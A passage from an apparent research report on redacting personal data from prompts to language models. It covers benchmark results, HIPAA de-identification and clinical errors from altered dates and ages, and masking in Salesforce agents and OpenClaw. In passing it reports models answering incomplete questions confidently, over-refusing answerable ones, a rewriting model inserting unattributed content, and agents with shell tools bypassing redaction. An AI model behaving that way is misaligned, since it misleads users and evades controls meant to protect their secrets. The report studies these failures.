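| Veilmind-4B, favouring usefulness | 87.0% | 72.8% |
| Veilmind-4B, favouring privacy | 66.0% | 40.5% |
| PUFT, fixed list of details | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| PUFT, adapting to the context | 48.0% | 42.4% |
| Papillon, optimised | 24.0% | 32.3% |

Veilmind-4B balances privacy and reply quality better than either version of PUFT on these prompts, but its private mode still lets through two in five sensitive statements and leaves a third of the replies worse than they would have been without editing. On a second benchmark, Papillon let through only 2.8% of the sensitive items, compared with 14.8% for Veilmind-4B's private mode, but Papillon's replies were again much worse.

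DeepSeek-V4-Flash also judged both columns, so Veilmind-4B was scored by the model it had learned from. A published example suggests that this scoring can be lenient. In it, the owner of a lending company asks for help with rising losses and customers who aren't repaying their loans. The tool listed both problems as sensitive, and both remain in the edited prompt, yet the prompt received a leakage score of zero.

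The rewriting step creates a new problem for the user because the small model can add content of its own. In another example, someone asks for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. Veilmind-4B changes this to a trip from a city in the Balkans to a city in Italy, and the remote model recommends the overnight ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. The itinerary the user reads adds a Serbian motorway and a crossing of the Strait of Otranto to reach Bari. The remote model wrote neither, and the second is wrong because the strait lies well south of the ferry route. The judge gave the reply full marks for usefulness. In the lending example, the small model added its own advice on loan limits and repayment periods. An ordinary restoration step only swaps names back, but here a weaker model writes part of the advice, and a user who doesn't know this will credit it to the stronger one.

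### Whether models notice that something is missing

Silent removal would do less harm if models noticed the gap and asked about it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easy version of this by giving models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Answers were scored by F1, which rises when a model names missing lines and falls when it names lines that are still there. A perfect score is 100.

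The best of the 14 models averaged 71.2, and none scored above 40 on code. Three of them scored at least 86 when the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them. Fu and colleagues think the cause may lie in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing for attention to pick out. Their evidence is that marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on code from 35.7 to 64.9.

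All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a model behind a redacting gateway has a harder task than any of the 14 did, because it never receives the original input.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested something closer to real use. Their AI judges read the transcript of a medical consultation and scored notes written from it. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note helped, but the method that caught the most still found only 37% of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that marking the gaps is no use to a judge because nobody knows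 where they are, whereas redaction software can locate the gaps because it creates them.

A missing detail can also be noticeable because the question can't be answered without it. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 274 problems that seem complete but lack something essential. One gives a contestant's total score in a mathematics contest but not the points per answer, and the task is to find how many answers were right. A reply scores 0 for silently inventing the missing information, 25 for stating an assumption, 50 for declining to answer, 75 for giving a formula with the unknown left in, and 100 for asking for the missing information.

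GPT-5 averaged a score of 20, and the other models averaged between 4 and 12. If GPT-5 had only invented the missing information or declined to answer, a score of 20 would mean that it declined two times in five. The exact figures call for some caution, because GPT-5's scores for the six kinds of missing information are all below 12 and so cannot average 20. Qwen3-8B scored only 9.6 when prompted to express its uncertainty. Training it on incomplete problems raised its score to 51.7 but made it slightly worse at ordinary mathematics.

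Models sometimes detect that information is missing and answer anyway. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before replying, often identified the problem early but then continued for two to four times their usual length without settling on that conclusion. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one model, after training on incomplete questions, recognised that information was missing in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. When the model recognised the gap but did not decline, the user would receive a definite answer to an incomplete question.

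Newer models do better on some tests. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models about changes in satellite images and included 12 questions that the available evidence could not settle. Each model tried these three times, and ten declined to answer in at least 30 of the 36 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each declined 35 times, and wrongly declined less than 5% of the time on questions that asked them to recognise something in an image. GPT-6 Astra declined all 36 times, but also declined 39% of the time on those recognition questions.

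A high rate of declining to answer therefore does not by itself show that a model has detected a gap. To test whether models declined because of a gap, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, asked each of 194 multiple-choice questions in two versions, one with the correct option and one with a false option in its place. Models could decline to answer either version. Across eight recent models, replacing the correct option raised the rate of declining by an average of only 5 percentage points. The largest rise was 11 points, for ChatGPT Astra, which declined 63% of the time even when the correct option was there. This may be partly because the models lacked the knowledge to answer the questions, and so could not detect that the correct option was missing.

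A model that receives a surrogate is in the same position. Careful reasoning can find the contradiction or unknown in an incomplete problem. But if the surrogate replaces one illness with another, a model that reasons better will give a better answer, but still about the wrong illness.

### Telling the model about the edit

The software could tell the model that the prompt has been altered. Deußer and colleagues tested this by putting one of two notices before prompts with numbered placeholders. The shorter notice described the prompt as anonymised and included the sentence "Some context may be missing; respond as accurately as possible." Neither notice consistently changed GPT-4o mini's scores on medical questions, MuSR or RGB.

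This does not settle whether such notices are useful. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and both notices included an instruction to go ahead and answer. On the benchmarks, answers earned credit only if they matched the reference answer. A notice cannot supply a missing fact, so there was little reason to expect more correct answers. It might turn a confident wrong answer into a question or a warning, but under this scoring that would also count as a failure.

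A fairer test would mark each gap where it occurs, state the type of detail removed, and let the model request the missing detail. Where surrogates were used, the test would have to identify the false values. A model told that Leeds and Bristol were stand-ins could still write the get-well card but decline to calculate the distance.

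## Clinical notes with dates, ages and places removed

Doctors calculate with some of the details that privacy rules single out, such as dates and ages. Hospitals still have reason to remove them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that data use agreements and institutional policy often bar hospitals from sending notes to models on other companies' servers. In the United States, HIPAA no longer restricts a note once it counts as de-identified.

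### Two legal routes

HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to meet the HIPAA standard. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not actually know that what remains could identify the patient. Most of the list, such as phone numbers and account numbers, has no bearing on treatment. Three of the rules do remove clinically useful facts:

- Only the year may remain of any date directly related to the patient, including dates of birth, admission, discharge and death. HHS applies this to the dates of laboratory tests too.
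- Ages over 89 become "90 or older", and so do birth years that would reveal such an age. For a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010, the record would give the birth year as "on or before 1920".
- Places smaller than a state go, except that the first three digits of a postcode may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people.

The same rules apply to free text and to the fields of a form.

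A state can be too large an area to help with a diagnosis. Valley fever, a fungal lung infection, is common around Bakersfield in California and rare on the state's northern coast. If a model is given only the state for a Bakersfield patient with a lasting cough, it has less reason to suggest a valley fever test than if it is given the city.

The other route, Expert Determination, requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to determine that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small" and to document the reasons. HHS sets no numerical limit for this risk and requires no particular qualification. An expert can keep facts that Safe Harbor removes. In one HHS example, the expert keeps each patient's age in days and compensates by cutting postcodes to two digits. But HHS warns that a risk assessment for one set of data may not suit another, so this route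 is harder to apply to a stream of notes that nobody has read in advance than Safe Harbor's fixed list, which is much easier to turn into software.

Software can also remove more than Safe Harbor requires. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) used pattern matching to redact dates and ages from hospital notes, although Safe Harbor allows years and ages up to 89. In an example from *Redakto*, "54-year-old female" becomes "[DATE] female" because the detector treats an age as a date. The same detector's category for places includes countries, so it could remove "Ghana" from a note about a feverish patient who has just returned from there, and a reader would lose a reason to suspect malaria.

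### A gap of 34 hours

Suppose a patient took the last dose of a blood thinner on 3 March at 22:00 and is due for surgery on 5 March at 08:00. The gap is 34 hours, so the operation can go ahead if the hospital's minimum is 24 hours. The way the redaction software edits the dates affects what a model can work out.

| Edit | Last dose | Surgery | Gap the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 March, 22:00 | 5 March, 08:00 | 34 hours |
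| Dates deleted | 22:00 | 08:00 | Apparently 10 hours |
| Numbered placeholders | DATE_1, 22:00 | DATE_2, 08:00 | 10, 34 or 58 hours, or longer |
| Both dates moved 11 days later | 14 March, 22:00 | 16 March, 08:00 | 34 hours |
| Dates moved 11 and 9 days later | 14 March, 22:00 | 14 March, 08:00 | Surgery 14 hours before the dose |

Deleting only the dates is risky because the two remaining times look like an evening and the next morning, so the model could advise postponing an operation that is safe to perform. A strict reading of Safe Harbor would remove the times too, since HHS rules out anything more specific than the year. This would improve the answer, because a model with no times is more likely to respond with a question about them than a model with two misleading ones.

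Date shifting moves every date in a patient's record by the same number of days, d, and the gap survives because d cancels out:

(t₂ + d) − (t₁ + d) = t₂ − t₁

If each date moves by its own amount, the gap changes by the difference between the two shifts. In the last row of the table, that difference is minus two days, so a gap of 34 hours becomes minus 14 hours.

A hospital that shifts dates will probably need an expert's approval. HHS does not accept parts or derivatives of the listed identifiers under Safe Harbor, and it lists replacing values with slightly different ones as a method experts use.

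*Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* (Cohen, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared forms of date shifting on 3.95 million hospitalisations in the Paris region. When all of a patient's dates moved by the same random amount, survival curves for pancreatic cancer stayed close to the originals for shifts of up to 100 days. Shifting the dates of birth, death and each hospital stay separately distorted the time from diagnosis to death and could change the order of events. Cohen and colleagues advise against separate shifts for any study of survival.

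A single shift still breaks the link to the calendar. In the Paris data, shifts of up to seven days left the weekly counts of influenza and bronchiolitis almost unchanged, while longer ones flattened the seasonal peaks. A longer shift could also move one patient's January fever to April, and a model might then rate influenza as less likely. MIMIC-III, a public database of US hospital records, avoids some of this because its date shifts preserve the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season, according to the review *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*.

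Other losses matter to researchers but hardly at all to a doctor asking about one patient. For example, shifting each patient's dates by a different amount makes it impossible to calculate bed occupancy or nurse workload, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*.

### A man of 93

The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. Doctors use it to set doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys. For a man, the estimate in millilitres per minute is

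(140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL).

A 93-year-old man who weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL has an estimated creatinine clearance of 47 × 58 / 93.6, or 29.1 mL/min. If the software records his age as 90, the estimate becomes 50 × 58 / 93.6, or 31.0 mL/min.

Dosing advice for several drugs changes when creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, falls below 30 mL/min. Below that level, doctors usually give treatment doses of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, once a day instead of twice. If a patient is older than 90 but the model receives the age as 90, it could overestimate clearance and recommend double the appropriate daily amount.

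The formula is approximate, and a careful doctor would not treat 29 and 31 as very different. But the error always makes the kidneys look healthier than the true age would, and it grows with age. A man of 100 with the same weight and creatinine has an estimated clearance of 24.8, and recording his age as 90 raises it by a quarter, to 31.0.

Replacing the age with "90 or older", Safe Harbor's own category, lets a model infer that 31.0 is the highest possible value. A plain "90" looks like an exact age, so the model has no reason to treat 31.0 as an upper limit.

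The hospital could instead calculate the clearance on its own computers and send only the result. It would also have to leave out the weight or the creatinine, because anyone who has both values and the result can solve the formula for the age. Even a result of "below 30" would, with those two values, show that this man is over 91.

### Training data and prompts

Research on de-identified notes often concerns training data, where performance losses tend to be small. Deußer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Swedish clinical model performed almost identically after training on text with surrogates in place of identifiers, and a study of five clinical language tasks that found losses of varying size.

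*Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example from University Hospital Essen, a model trained to find the passages in hospital records that answer a question. The team trained one version on 400,000 documents from about 164,000 patients, and a second on the same documents with personal details replaced by surrogates. The table below gives each version's mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the results. The model scored 0.14 before this training, so the version trained on surrogates kept about 85% of the improvement gained by training on the original documents.

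For prompts, the benchmarks on which Deußer and colleagues tried numbered placeholders include 500 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Task | Text edited | Model | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages in hospital records | Training data | Arzideh and colleagues' model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Medical exam questions | Prompt | Gemma-2-27B | 94% | 87% |
| Medical exam questions | Prompt | GPT-4o mini | 88% | 83% |
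| Medical exam questions | Prompt | Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 83% |
| Medical exam questions | Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 88% |
| Medical exam questions | Prompt | Teuken-7B | 37% | 34% |

The two kinds of score are not comparable, but there is good reason to expect edits to prompts to do more harm than edits to training data. A model trained on thousands of records can learn how doctors describe kidney failure without seeing any patient's real birthday, but a prompt about one patient may contain the only copy of a fact that the answer depends on.

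The exam results are also an uncertain guide to real notes. The questions contained only about 2.5 detected items each. Real notes contain many more dates and names, so the losses could be larger, or they could be smaller if the notes repeat important facts in several places. Some of the lost points may come from detection errors rather than from hiding anyone's identity. In the medical example where labels replaced three answer options, the software also changed "his wife" to an invented woman's name but left the patient's age in place.

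*Redakto* reports small losses from redaction, including on one medical task, where classifiers trained on original text sorted redacted sentences spoken by doctors into 20 kinds of intent. A classifier can tell that a doctor is introducing a patient with facial pain without knowing that the patient is 54. But a doctor choosing a treatment may need the age, so the result can't be assumed to hold for clinical advice.

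### Clinical words removed by mistake

De-identification software also deletes words that no privacy rule covers. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) examined 500 wrongly removed or changed words for each of several tools. A computer scientist and a physician decided which of these errors changed clinical information, as when a tool deletes "stop" from "stop smoking". Physicians then rated a change as high severity if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

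The notes were 204 referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The last column of the table is the share of relevant changes multiplied by each tool's average number of wrong removals per note.

| Notes | Tool | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | High severity | Estimated relevant changes per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 22 | 15 | 4.0 |
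| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2.1 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 13.9 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 4.3 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 12.6 |

Llama 3.3 probably damaged each referral letter least because it made far fewer wrong removals overall, although its sample contained the most relevant changes. On discharge summaries, even the best tool changed about four clinically relevant words per note. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested nine models on 3,650 records from a UK hospital group and found that the smaller language models often removed too much or invented content.

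Aghakasiri and colleagues also built an automatic measure of lost clinical information, in which a language model compares passages before and after editing. They instructed the model to count a removed age as a loss but to treat masked dates of tests and visits as harmless. A tool could therefore get a nearly perfect score after deleting the dates in the surgery example. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure, and most tools scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1. Those scores are weak evidence of whether a model could still work out how long ago a patient had their last dose.

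Presidio, the detector that many gateways use, scored only 0.89 in that comparison. It found 91% of the identifying words, but 39% of the words it flagged did not identify anyone.

### Whose names get through

The opposite error, a missed name, is more likely for some patients than for others. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine detection tools on 16,000 notes, made by inserting names from 16 groups into 100 templates based on real hospital records. The notes contained 116,160 mentions of names.

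Most of the tools performed unequally by race, gender and how common a name was. On average, they were better at finding rare names associated with White Americans than much more common names associated with Asian Americans. The rare first names occurred only five times in US records for the 2000s, so rarity alone cannot explain the gap.

Tools also missed names more often when the name was an ordinary English word. One surname in the test was Spikes, which a detector could easily mistake for part of a sentence about a fever. Most tools also did worse when a name suggested a different gender from the rest of the note.

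The language library spaCy found 62.9% of the names, Amazon's medical service 92.5%, and another library, flair, 97.4%. Xiao and colleagues retrained two of the tools, including spaCy, on clinical text with more varied names. Retraining improved both tools' overall results and narrowed the gaps.

More recent models have a similar weakness. Zambare and colleagues trained detectors on notes with typical US identifiers, then tested them on English notes with names, addresses and other details drawn from Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, French and other traditions. The detectors performed substantially worse on the second set. Further training on varied identifiers helped, and small models trained this way outperformed much larger ones.

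A hospital that reports only an average leak rate would hide differences in how well redaction protects each patient. Two patients might lose the same dates and ages from their notes, and so get equally weakened answers, while the redaction hides only one patient's name from the provider.

### What the clinician would need to see

After the dates are restored, the clinician in the surgery example might read: "The last dose was on 3 March at 22:00 and surgery is on 5 March at 08:00, so only 10 hours have passed." The clinician can easily see from the dates that the gap is 34 hours. If the answer says only that the last dose was too recent and surgery should wait, the clinician can't check the calculation behind it.

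The error in the kidney example is harder to catch because an answer that gives the man's restored age of 93 and a clearance of 31 mL/min looks plausible. The clinician would have to redo the calculation to find the error.

Showing clinicians the text that the model received next to the original note would let them see which clinical facts the software removed and which names it missed. This wouldn't reduce patients' privacy, because the clinician already has access to the record. But the discharge summaries in Aghakasiri and colleagues' study contained 70 sensitive words on average, and few clinicians would check every edit. Zambare and colleagues cite a study in which people needed about 87 seconds to de-identify a note by hand, so a full check could take up much of the time that the software saves.

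A short list of the edited facts that the answer relied on would be more practical. For the 93-year-old man, the list would show that the model received his age as 90 and used it to calculate the clearance. For shifted dates, it would show whether all the dates moved together, since the intervals are reliable only if they did. If the advice to postpone surgery came with the line "time since last dose: 10 hours, dates removed", a clinician with the chart open could correct it at once.

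## Agents that act on masked data: Salesforce and OpenClaw

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a database search or a program that edits files, over several steps to complete a task. A clinician who doubts an answer can check it against the patient's chart before acting, but an agent may act before anyone has read an answer. Each tool's output becomes part of the model's next prompt, so a masked value can end up in several programs that need the real one.

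### What an agent does with a masked value

Suppose a sales representative tells an agent, "Find Halvorsen Marine in our customer database, email its contact about the overdue invoice, and update the record." Middleware replaces "Halvorsen Marine" with ORG_1 before the model receives the request.

The agent needs the name Halvorsen Marine to search the database. If it searches for ORG_1, the search returns nothing, and the agent may report that Halvorsen Marine is not a customer. The representative has no reason to suspect that the agent searched for something else.

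If the search does work, the middleware masks the record before it reaches the model, replacing the contact's email address with EMAIL_1. The model then passes EMAIL_1 to the email program as a tool argument (a value that tells a tool what to act on), and the program cannot send the message because EMAIL_1 is not an email address.

Updating the record is riskier. If the agent writes the whole record back as it received it, EMAIL_1 replaces the real address in the database. Other people who use the record then lose the address, whereas a failed restoration in a chat spoils only one answer.

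To prevent these failures, the middleware has to restore the originals in every tool call as well as in the final answer, and mask each tool's output again. This is enough when the model only has to copy a value, but not when it has to reason about the value, for example to pick the sales office nearest to CITY_1. Some tools, such as web search, may run on the model provider's servers, and restoring a detail there would disclose it to the provider.

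Surrogates can cause worse mistakes than placeholders. Suppose the middleware changes Halvorsen Marine to Northgate Shipping, the model shortens this to "Northgate", and the restoration step fails to change it back. The search may then find a real customer called Northgate, whereas a search for the placeholder ORG_1 would have found nobody. As a result, the agent may email the wrong company about a debt.

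Small error rates also add up over a long task. If masking caused errors in 5% of steps at random, a ten-step task would avoid them about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Agents can recover from some errors, for example by trying another search, but that takes time and money.

### Why Salesforce turned masking off

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers. Its Einstein Trust Layer is middleware between that software and language models. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* describes two ways the layer finds sensitive data. Pattern-based masking looks for text that matches known patterns, such as social security numbers. With field-based masking, the software masks the contents of any database field that a company has classified as sensitive.

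Field-based masking avoids much of the guesswork in detection. A detector may not recognise Spikes as a surname in a sentence, but software that takes the word from a surname field can identify it by the field's label. These labels are less useful for a name that someone has typed into a prompt or a free-text note.

Salesforce describes the replacements as fictional but realistic, which makes them surrogates. Its software restores the originals in the reply. The company says both steps happen in the background, so a worker could use the product for months without knowing about them.

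Salesforce has since disabled masking for Agentforce, its product for building agents, but still masks prompts in other features, such as Service Replies and Field Summaries. The company says it made the change because masking adds delay and hinders the parts of Agentforce that plan and carry out actions, and because many customers reported less accurate responses with masking on. In its example, a user asks an agent to look up one customer's record and list similar accounts. If masking hides that customer's details, the agent can't tell which accounts are similar.

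Salesforce does not report how much delay masking added, how many customers complained or how far accuracy fell. Delay is the least convincing of its reasons because it depends so much on the method. Agyemang and colleagues' tool was slow only when a small model also rephrased the text, and Salesforce's method, which uses patterns and field labels, sounds more like plain redaction.

The claim that masking made agents less accurate is easier to believe. In Deußer and colleagues' tests, placeholders made answers about supplied documents much worse, and an agent that reads customer records does similar work. Salesforce had also promoted masking as part of its security, so it was awkward to admit that masking made agents worse. But the company sells Agentforce and benefits if its agents look faster and more capable. It could measure the effect by giving agents the same tasks with masking on and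 off and publishing how many they completed.

### What Salesforce relies on instead

Salesforce has zero-retention agreements that bar major model providers from keeping customers' data or training on it. Customers can also limit what an agent may do and which data it may read. Salesforce also announced an option to run models inside its own "trust boundary", starting with Anthropic's Claude. These models run through Amazon Bedrock, a model-hosting service, and the traffic stays encrypted within Salesforce's private network.

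Each of these measures deals with different risks.

| What could go wrong | Masking | Zero-retention agreement | Access controls | Model inside Salesforce's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside provider keeps prompts | The stored text lacks the details that the software caught | The contract forbids it | The stored text can include anything the agent may read | The outside provider receives no prompts |
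| An attacker reads prompts while the provider is processing them | The attacker sees only what the software missed | No protection | The attacker sees only what the agent may read | The attacker would have to get into Salesforce's network |
| The agent shows a customer's record to the wrong person | No protection, because the software restores the details | No protection | The controls can prevent it | No protection |

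A zero-retention agreement covers the whole prompt, including surnames that a detector would miss and descriptions that identify someone without naming them, but the customer has to trust the provider to honor it. Masking requires less trust for the details it catches, because the provider never receives them.

If the model is hosted inside Salesforce's boundary, customers have to trust few new people with their records, because Salesforce already stores them. Hosting the model there is therefore the most natural replacement for masking, but it only helps customers who choose one of the hosted models. Customers who choose other models still rely mainly on the agreement with the provider.

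Disabling masking removes the errors it caused, but it leaves users just as unsure what happens to their prompts. Service Replies may mask a worker's prompt about a customer, while Agentforce may send it unmasked. Someone who has heard that Salesforce masks personal data could reasonably assume that both products do.

### Masking the logs and leaving the prompt alone

*Mask Your Logs, Not Your Prompts*, an article from a company that hosts gateways, makes a more general case against masking prompts. It distinguishes sending personal data to the model's provider from storing it in one's own logs, two worries that people often treat as one. It argues that a model has to read the real text to do its job and that the danger comes from storage, so an organisation should send the prompt unchanged and mask only the copy it keeps.

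Some of the evidence comes from 109 informal tests by an engineer who sells a competing kind of masking tool. The detector found 89% of the sensitive items, but it missed the short name Li in a table and mistook the word "will" for a name. Names also came out garbled when a streamed reply delivered them in pieces. A model could refuse a whole request because a label appeared next to the words "social security number", which is a particular problem for agents because one refused step can stop a task halfway.

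The article also argues that masking makes models more expensive to use. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for input when the start of a prompt exactly matches one they recently processed. Agents often resend the same growing conversation at every step, so this discount can save them a lot of money. But masking loses the discount only if the replacements change between requests. A tool that always replaces Halvorsen Marine with ORG_1 keeps the discount because the opening text stays the same.

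Another of the article's claims about cost is speculative. It cites a study in which small changes to prompt wording made coding agents process 2.4 to 7.4 times as much text, with no better results. The article acknowledges that the study did not test masking.

The article's main weakness is its claim that the model was never the risk. It calls the provider's retention policy a separate question, but that policy is one of the main reasons organisations mask prompts. Masking the logs doesn't affect copies that the provider keeps. An organisation that also has a zero-retention agreement covers both places where a prompt might be stored, provided that the agreement holds and the log masking works as intended. Fernandes's test of LiteLLM, in which log masking changed the live answer, is a reason to check the masking.

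An agent's log can also become part of a later prompt. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through apps such as Telegram and Slack. A 2026 release extended its redaction of sensitive content to every way the software writes session transcripts (OpenClaw, 2026). But its agents also have a tool for reading earlier sessions. If a user gave the agent an account number on Monday and the software masked it in the transcript, an agent that reads the transcript on Friday will find only the mask.

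OpenClaw's *fix(security)* change also removes credentials from what the session history tool returns. The code records whether it changed the text, so the software can distinguish an edited passage from one that never contained a secret.

### A marker that has to survive a save

OpenClaw's settings file can hold passwords, keys for paid models and credentials for chat apps, alongside ordinary choices such as the colour of the interface. Before a change in early February 2026, any program connected to OpenClaw's central process could request the settings and receive all these secrets in readable form.

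The description of change 9858, an OpenClaw security fix, gives the web control panel as an example of such a program. Agents can also edit the settings, and OpenClaw's configuration reference specifies which tool they should call first. An agent that reads the settings through the same interface as the control panel gets the same masked copy.

The software uses each setting's name to decide whether to mask its value. In the original version, if the name contained "token", "password", "secret" or "api key", the software replaced the value with a marker containing the words OPENCLAW_REDACTED. Every secret got the same marker, whatever its type or length.

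The marker then has to survive a save. Someone who changes the colour in the control panel sends back a set of settings in which markers stand where the secrets were. Before writing the file, the software compares each sensitive setting with the version on disk:

- If the setting contains the marker, the software puts the old secret back.
- If it contains a new value, the software saves the new value.
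- If it contains the marker but the file on disk has no such setting, the software rejects the save and asks for an explicit value.

This lets people edit the settings without seeing the passwords. An obvious marker also works better here than a surrogate. If the software had shown a realistic false password and then failed to restore the original, it would have saved the false one, and nobody would have noticed until a login failed.

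Every secret has the same marker, though, so the software has to use the setting's place in the file to determine which secret belongs there. The original code matched list items by position, so if a user deleted the first of two accounts, the remaining account would have moved up and received the deleted account's password. A numbered placeholder for each secret would have avoided this.

### When "token" matched too much

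In AI software, "token" can mean a credential that lets a program log in or a unit of text that a language model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The setting maxTokens limits the length of a model's reply and is not a secret, but the software masked it because its name contains "token".

| Setting | Value on disk | Value in the masked copy | Format required |
|---|---|---|---|
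| botToken (a chat app credential) | The secret | The marker | Text |
| maxTokens (longest reply) | 65536 | The marker | A number |
| seamColor (an interface colour) | #0088cc | #0088cc | Text |

The code for a full save checked the format of the settings before it restored the originals. The marker is text, so it passed the check where it replaced a credential but failed where it replaced a number. A user who changed only the colour could therefore have had the save rejected because of a length limit they had not touched. The code for partial updates restored the originals before checking, which should have avoided the problem.

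Two contributors fixed the fault separately. OpenClaw's *fix(config): avoid redacting maxTokens-like fields*, by constansino, describes a validation failure when settings were sent out and returned. A fix by niceysam, dated 12 February in the commit list of OpenClaw (2026), responds to issue 13236 and describes a more serious fault, in which the marker replaced maxTokens and corrupted the settings. A save that failed validation would leave the file intact, so the two descriptions may concern different ways of saving. Neither identifies the program that wrote the marker.

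Masking also caused problems for anyone who only wanted to read the setting. An agent asked to raise the reply limit by half would have seen a marker instead of the current value, 65536, so it could not have calculated the new limit and might have guessed one.

Constansino's fix masked only settings whose names end in "token", so accessToken stayed hidden while maxTokens became visible. This narrower rule could expose a secret with an unusual name, such as botTokenBackup. Niceysam's fix exempted a list of harmless names, including maxTokens and maxOutputTokens. This keeps secrets with unusual names masked, but someone has to extend the list whenever a developer adds a harmless setting with "token" in its name. OpenClaw released both fixes in version 2026.2.12.

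The list's entry for maxTokens later turned out not to work, because it was written as "maxtokens" and the comparison was case-sensitive. By then, constansino's narrower rule was enough to keep maxTokens visible. OpenClaw's fix number 16148 made the comparison ignore case and kept an exemption for passwordFile, a setting that contains the location of a password file, not the password.

The tests in that fix show that OpenClaw already used a more reliable method for its built-in settings. The developers had labelled each secret as sensitive, and the software followed the labels. It used the name rules as a fallback for settings that extensions add. Salesforce's field-based masking is much the same, and both methods work because whoever defines a field knows what it will contain.

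OpenClaw has also added checks to protect its settings file from damage. According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*, the software rejects an invalid save before it changes the file and keeps the rejected version for the user to inspect. It keeps a copy of the last settings known to work, but does not update that copy with settings that contain a redaction marker. It also blocks saves that would shrink the file by more than half, unless the program making the change explicitly allows it. These checks would catch some mistakes by an agent that rewrites the whole file.

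### Giving the agent a reference instead of a mask

Masking also missed some secrets in versions before 2026.4.14, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-43528 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

The developers have meanwhile extended masking to more places. Since OpenClaw's *security(cli)* change, the command that prints a setting reads from the masked copy. A script that used this command to fetch a login key would now get the marker instead.

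OpenClaw's *Secrets management* describes another approach, in which the settings file contains a reference to a secret instead of the secret itself. The software uses the reference to look up the real value in an environment variable, a separate file or a password manager such as 1Password. An agent can read the reference, copy it and write it back without exposing or losing the secret, so the software doesn't need to mask or restore anything.

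References protect secrets only if the agent can't reach another copy. OpenClaw warns that if a password remains in a readable file, an agent with file or shell tools can open the file and bypass the redaction. Users who switch to references therefore have to remove the old passwords from the settings file and several other files.

This approach suits credentials because the software can log in without the model seeing the password. A reference to a customer's industry or size would not help the Salesforce agent find similar accounts any more than a mask would, because the agent has to compare the actual values.

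## Who can still be identified after redaction

Hiding a name protects someone only if the rest of the text does not identify them. Leak rates don't measure this, because they count a missed job title and a missed birth date equally, although far fewer people share a birth date than a job title. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk more directly by estimating how likely an attacker would be to pick the right person out of the whole US population, using only what redaction leaves in the text.

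### From leftover details to a risk

The benchmark starts from a public sample of individual records from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. Krčo and colleagues used nine indirect identifiers: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each test case, they chose five of these at random, then looked for a record whose five details alone would identify the right person with a probability above 90%. They also added an invented direct identifier, such as a name, a phone number or a home address.

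GPT-4.1 then wrote a text around each of 100 such people, in three levels of difficulty. Each text was a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript. The easy version gives the details in their standard form. The hard version keeps them but writes them in slang, formats them oddly or partly masks them. The third version has no direct identifier and only implies the details through context.

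After a redaction tool has edited the text, GPT-4.1 plays the attacker and guesses each detail. The benchmark keeps the correct guesses and turns them into a risk, R:

- If the attacker recovers a direct identifier, R = 1.
- Otherwise, R is the estimated probability of picking the right person from the US population with the indirect identifiers that the attacker recovered.

A person counts as identified if R is above 0.2, meaning that fewer than five people share the inferred details. This threshold comes from k-anonymity, a rule for publishing data under which every record must share its indirect identifiers with at least k − 1 others. If k people fit a description equally well, a guess is right with probability 1/k, so k = 5 gives 0.2. England's health service recommends k = 5 for data releases, but Krčo and colleagues call it lenient and cite a UN humanitarian office that accepts a risk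 of at most 5%.

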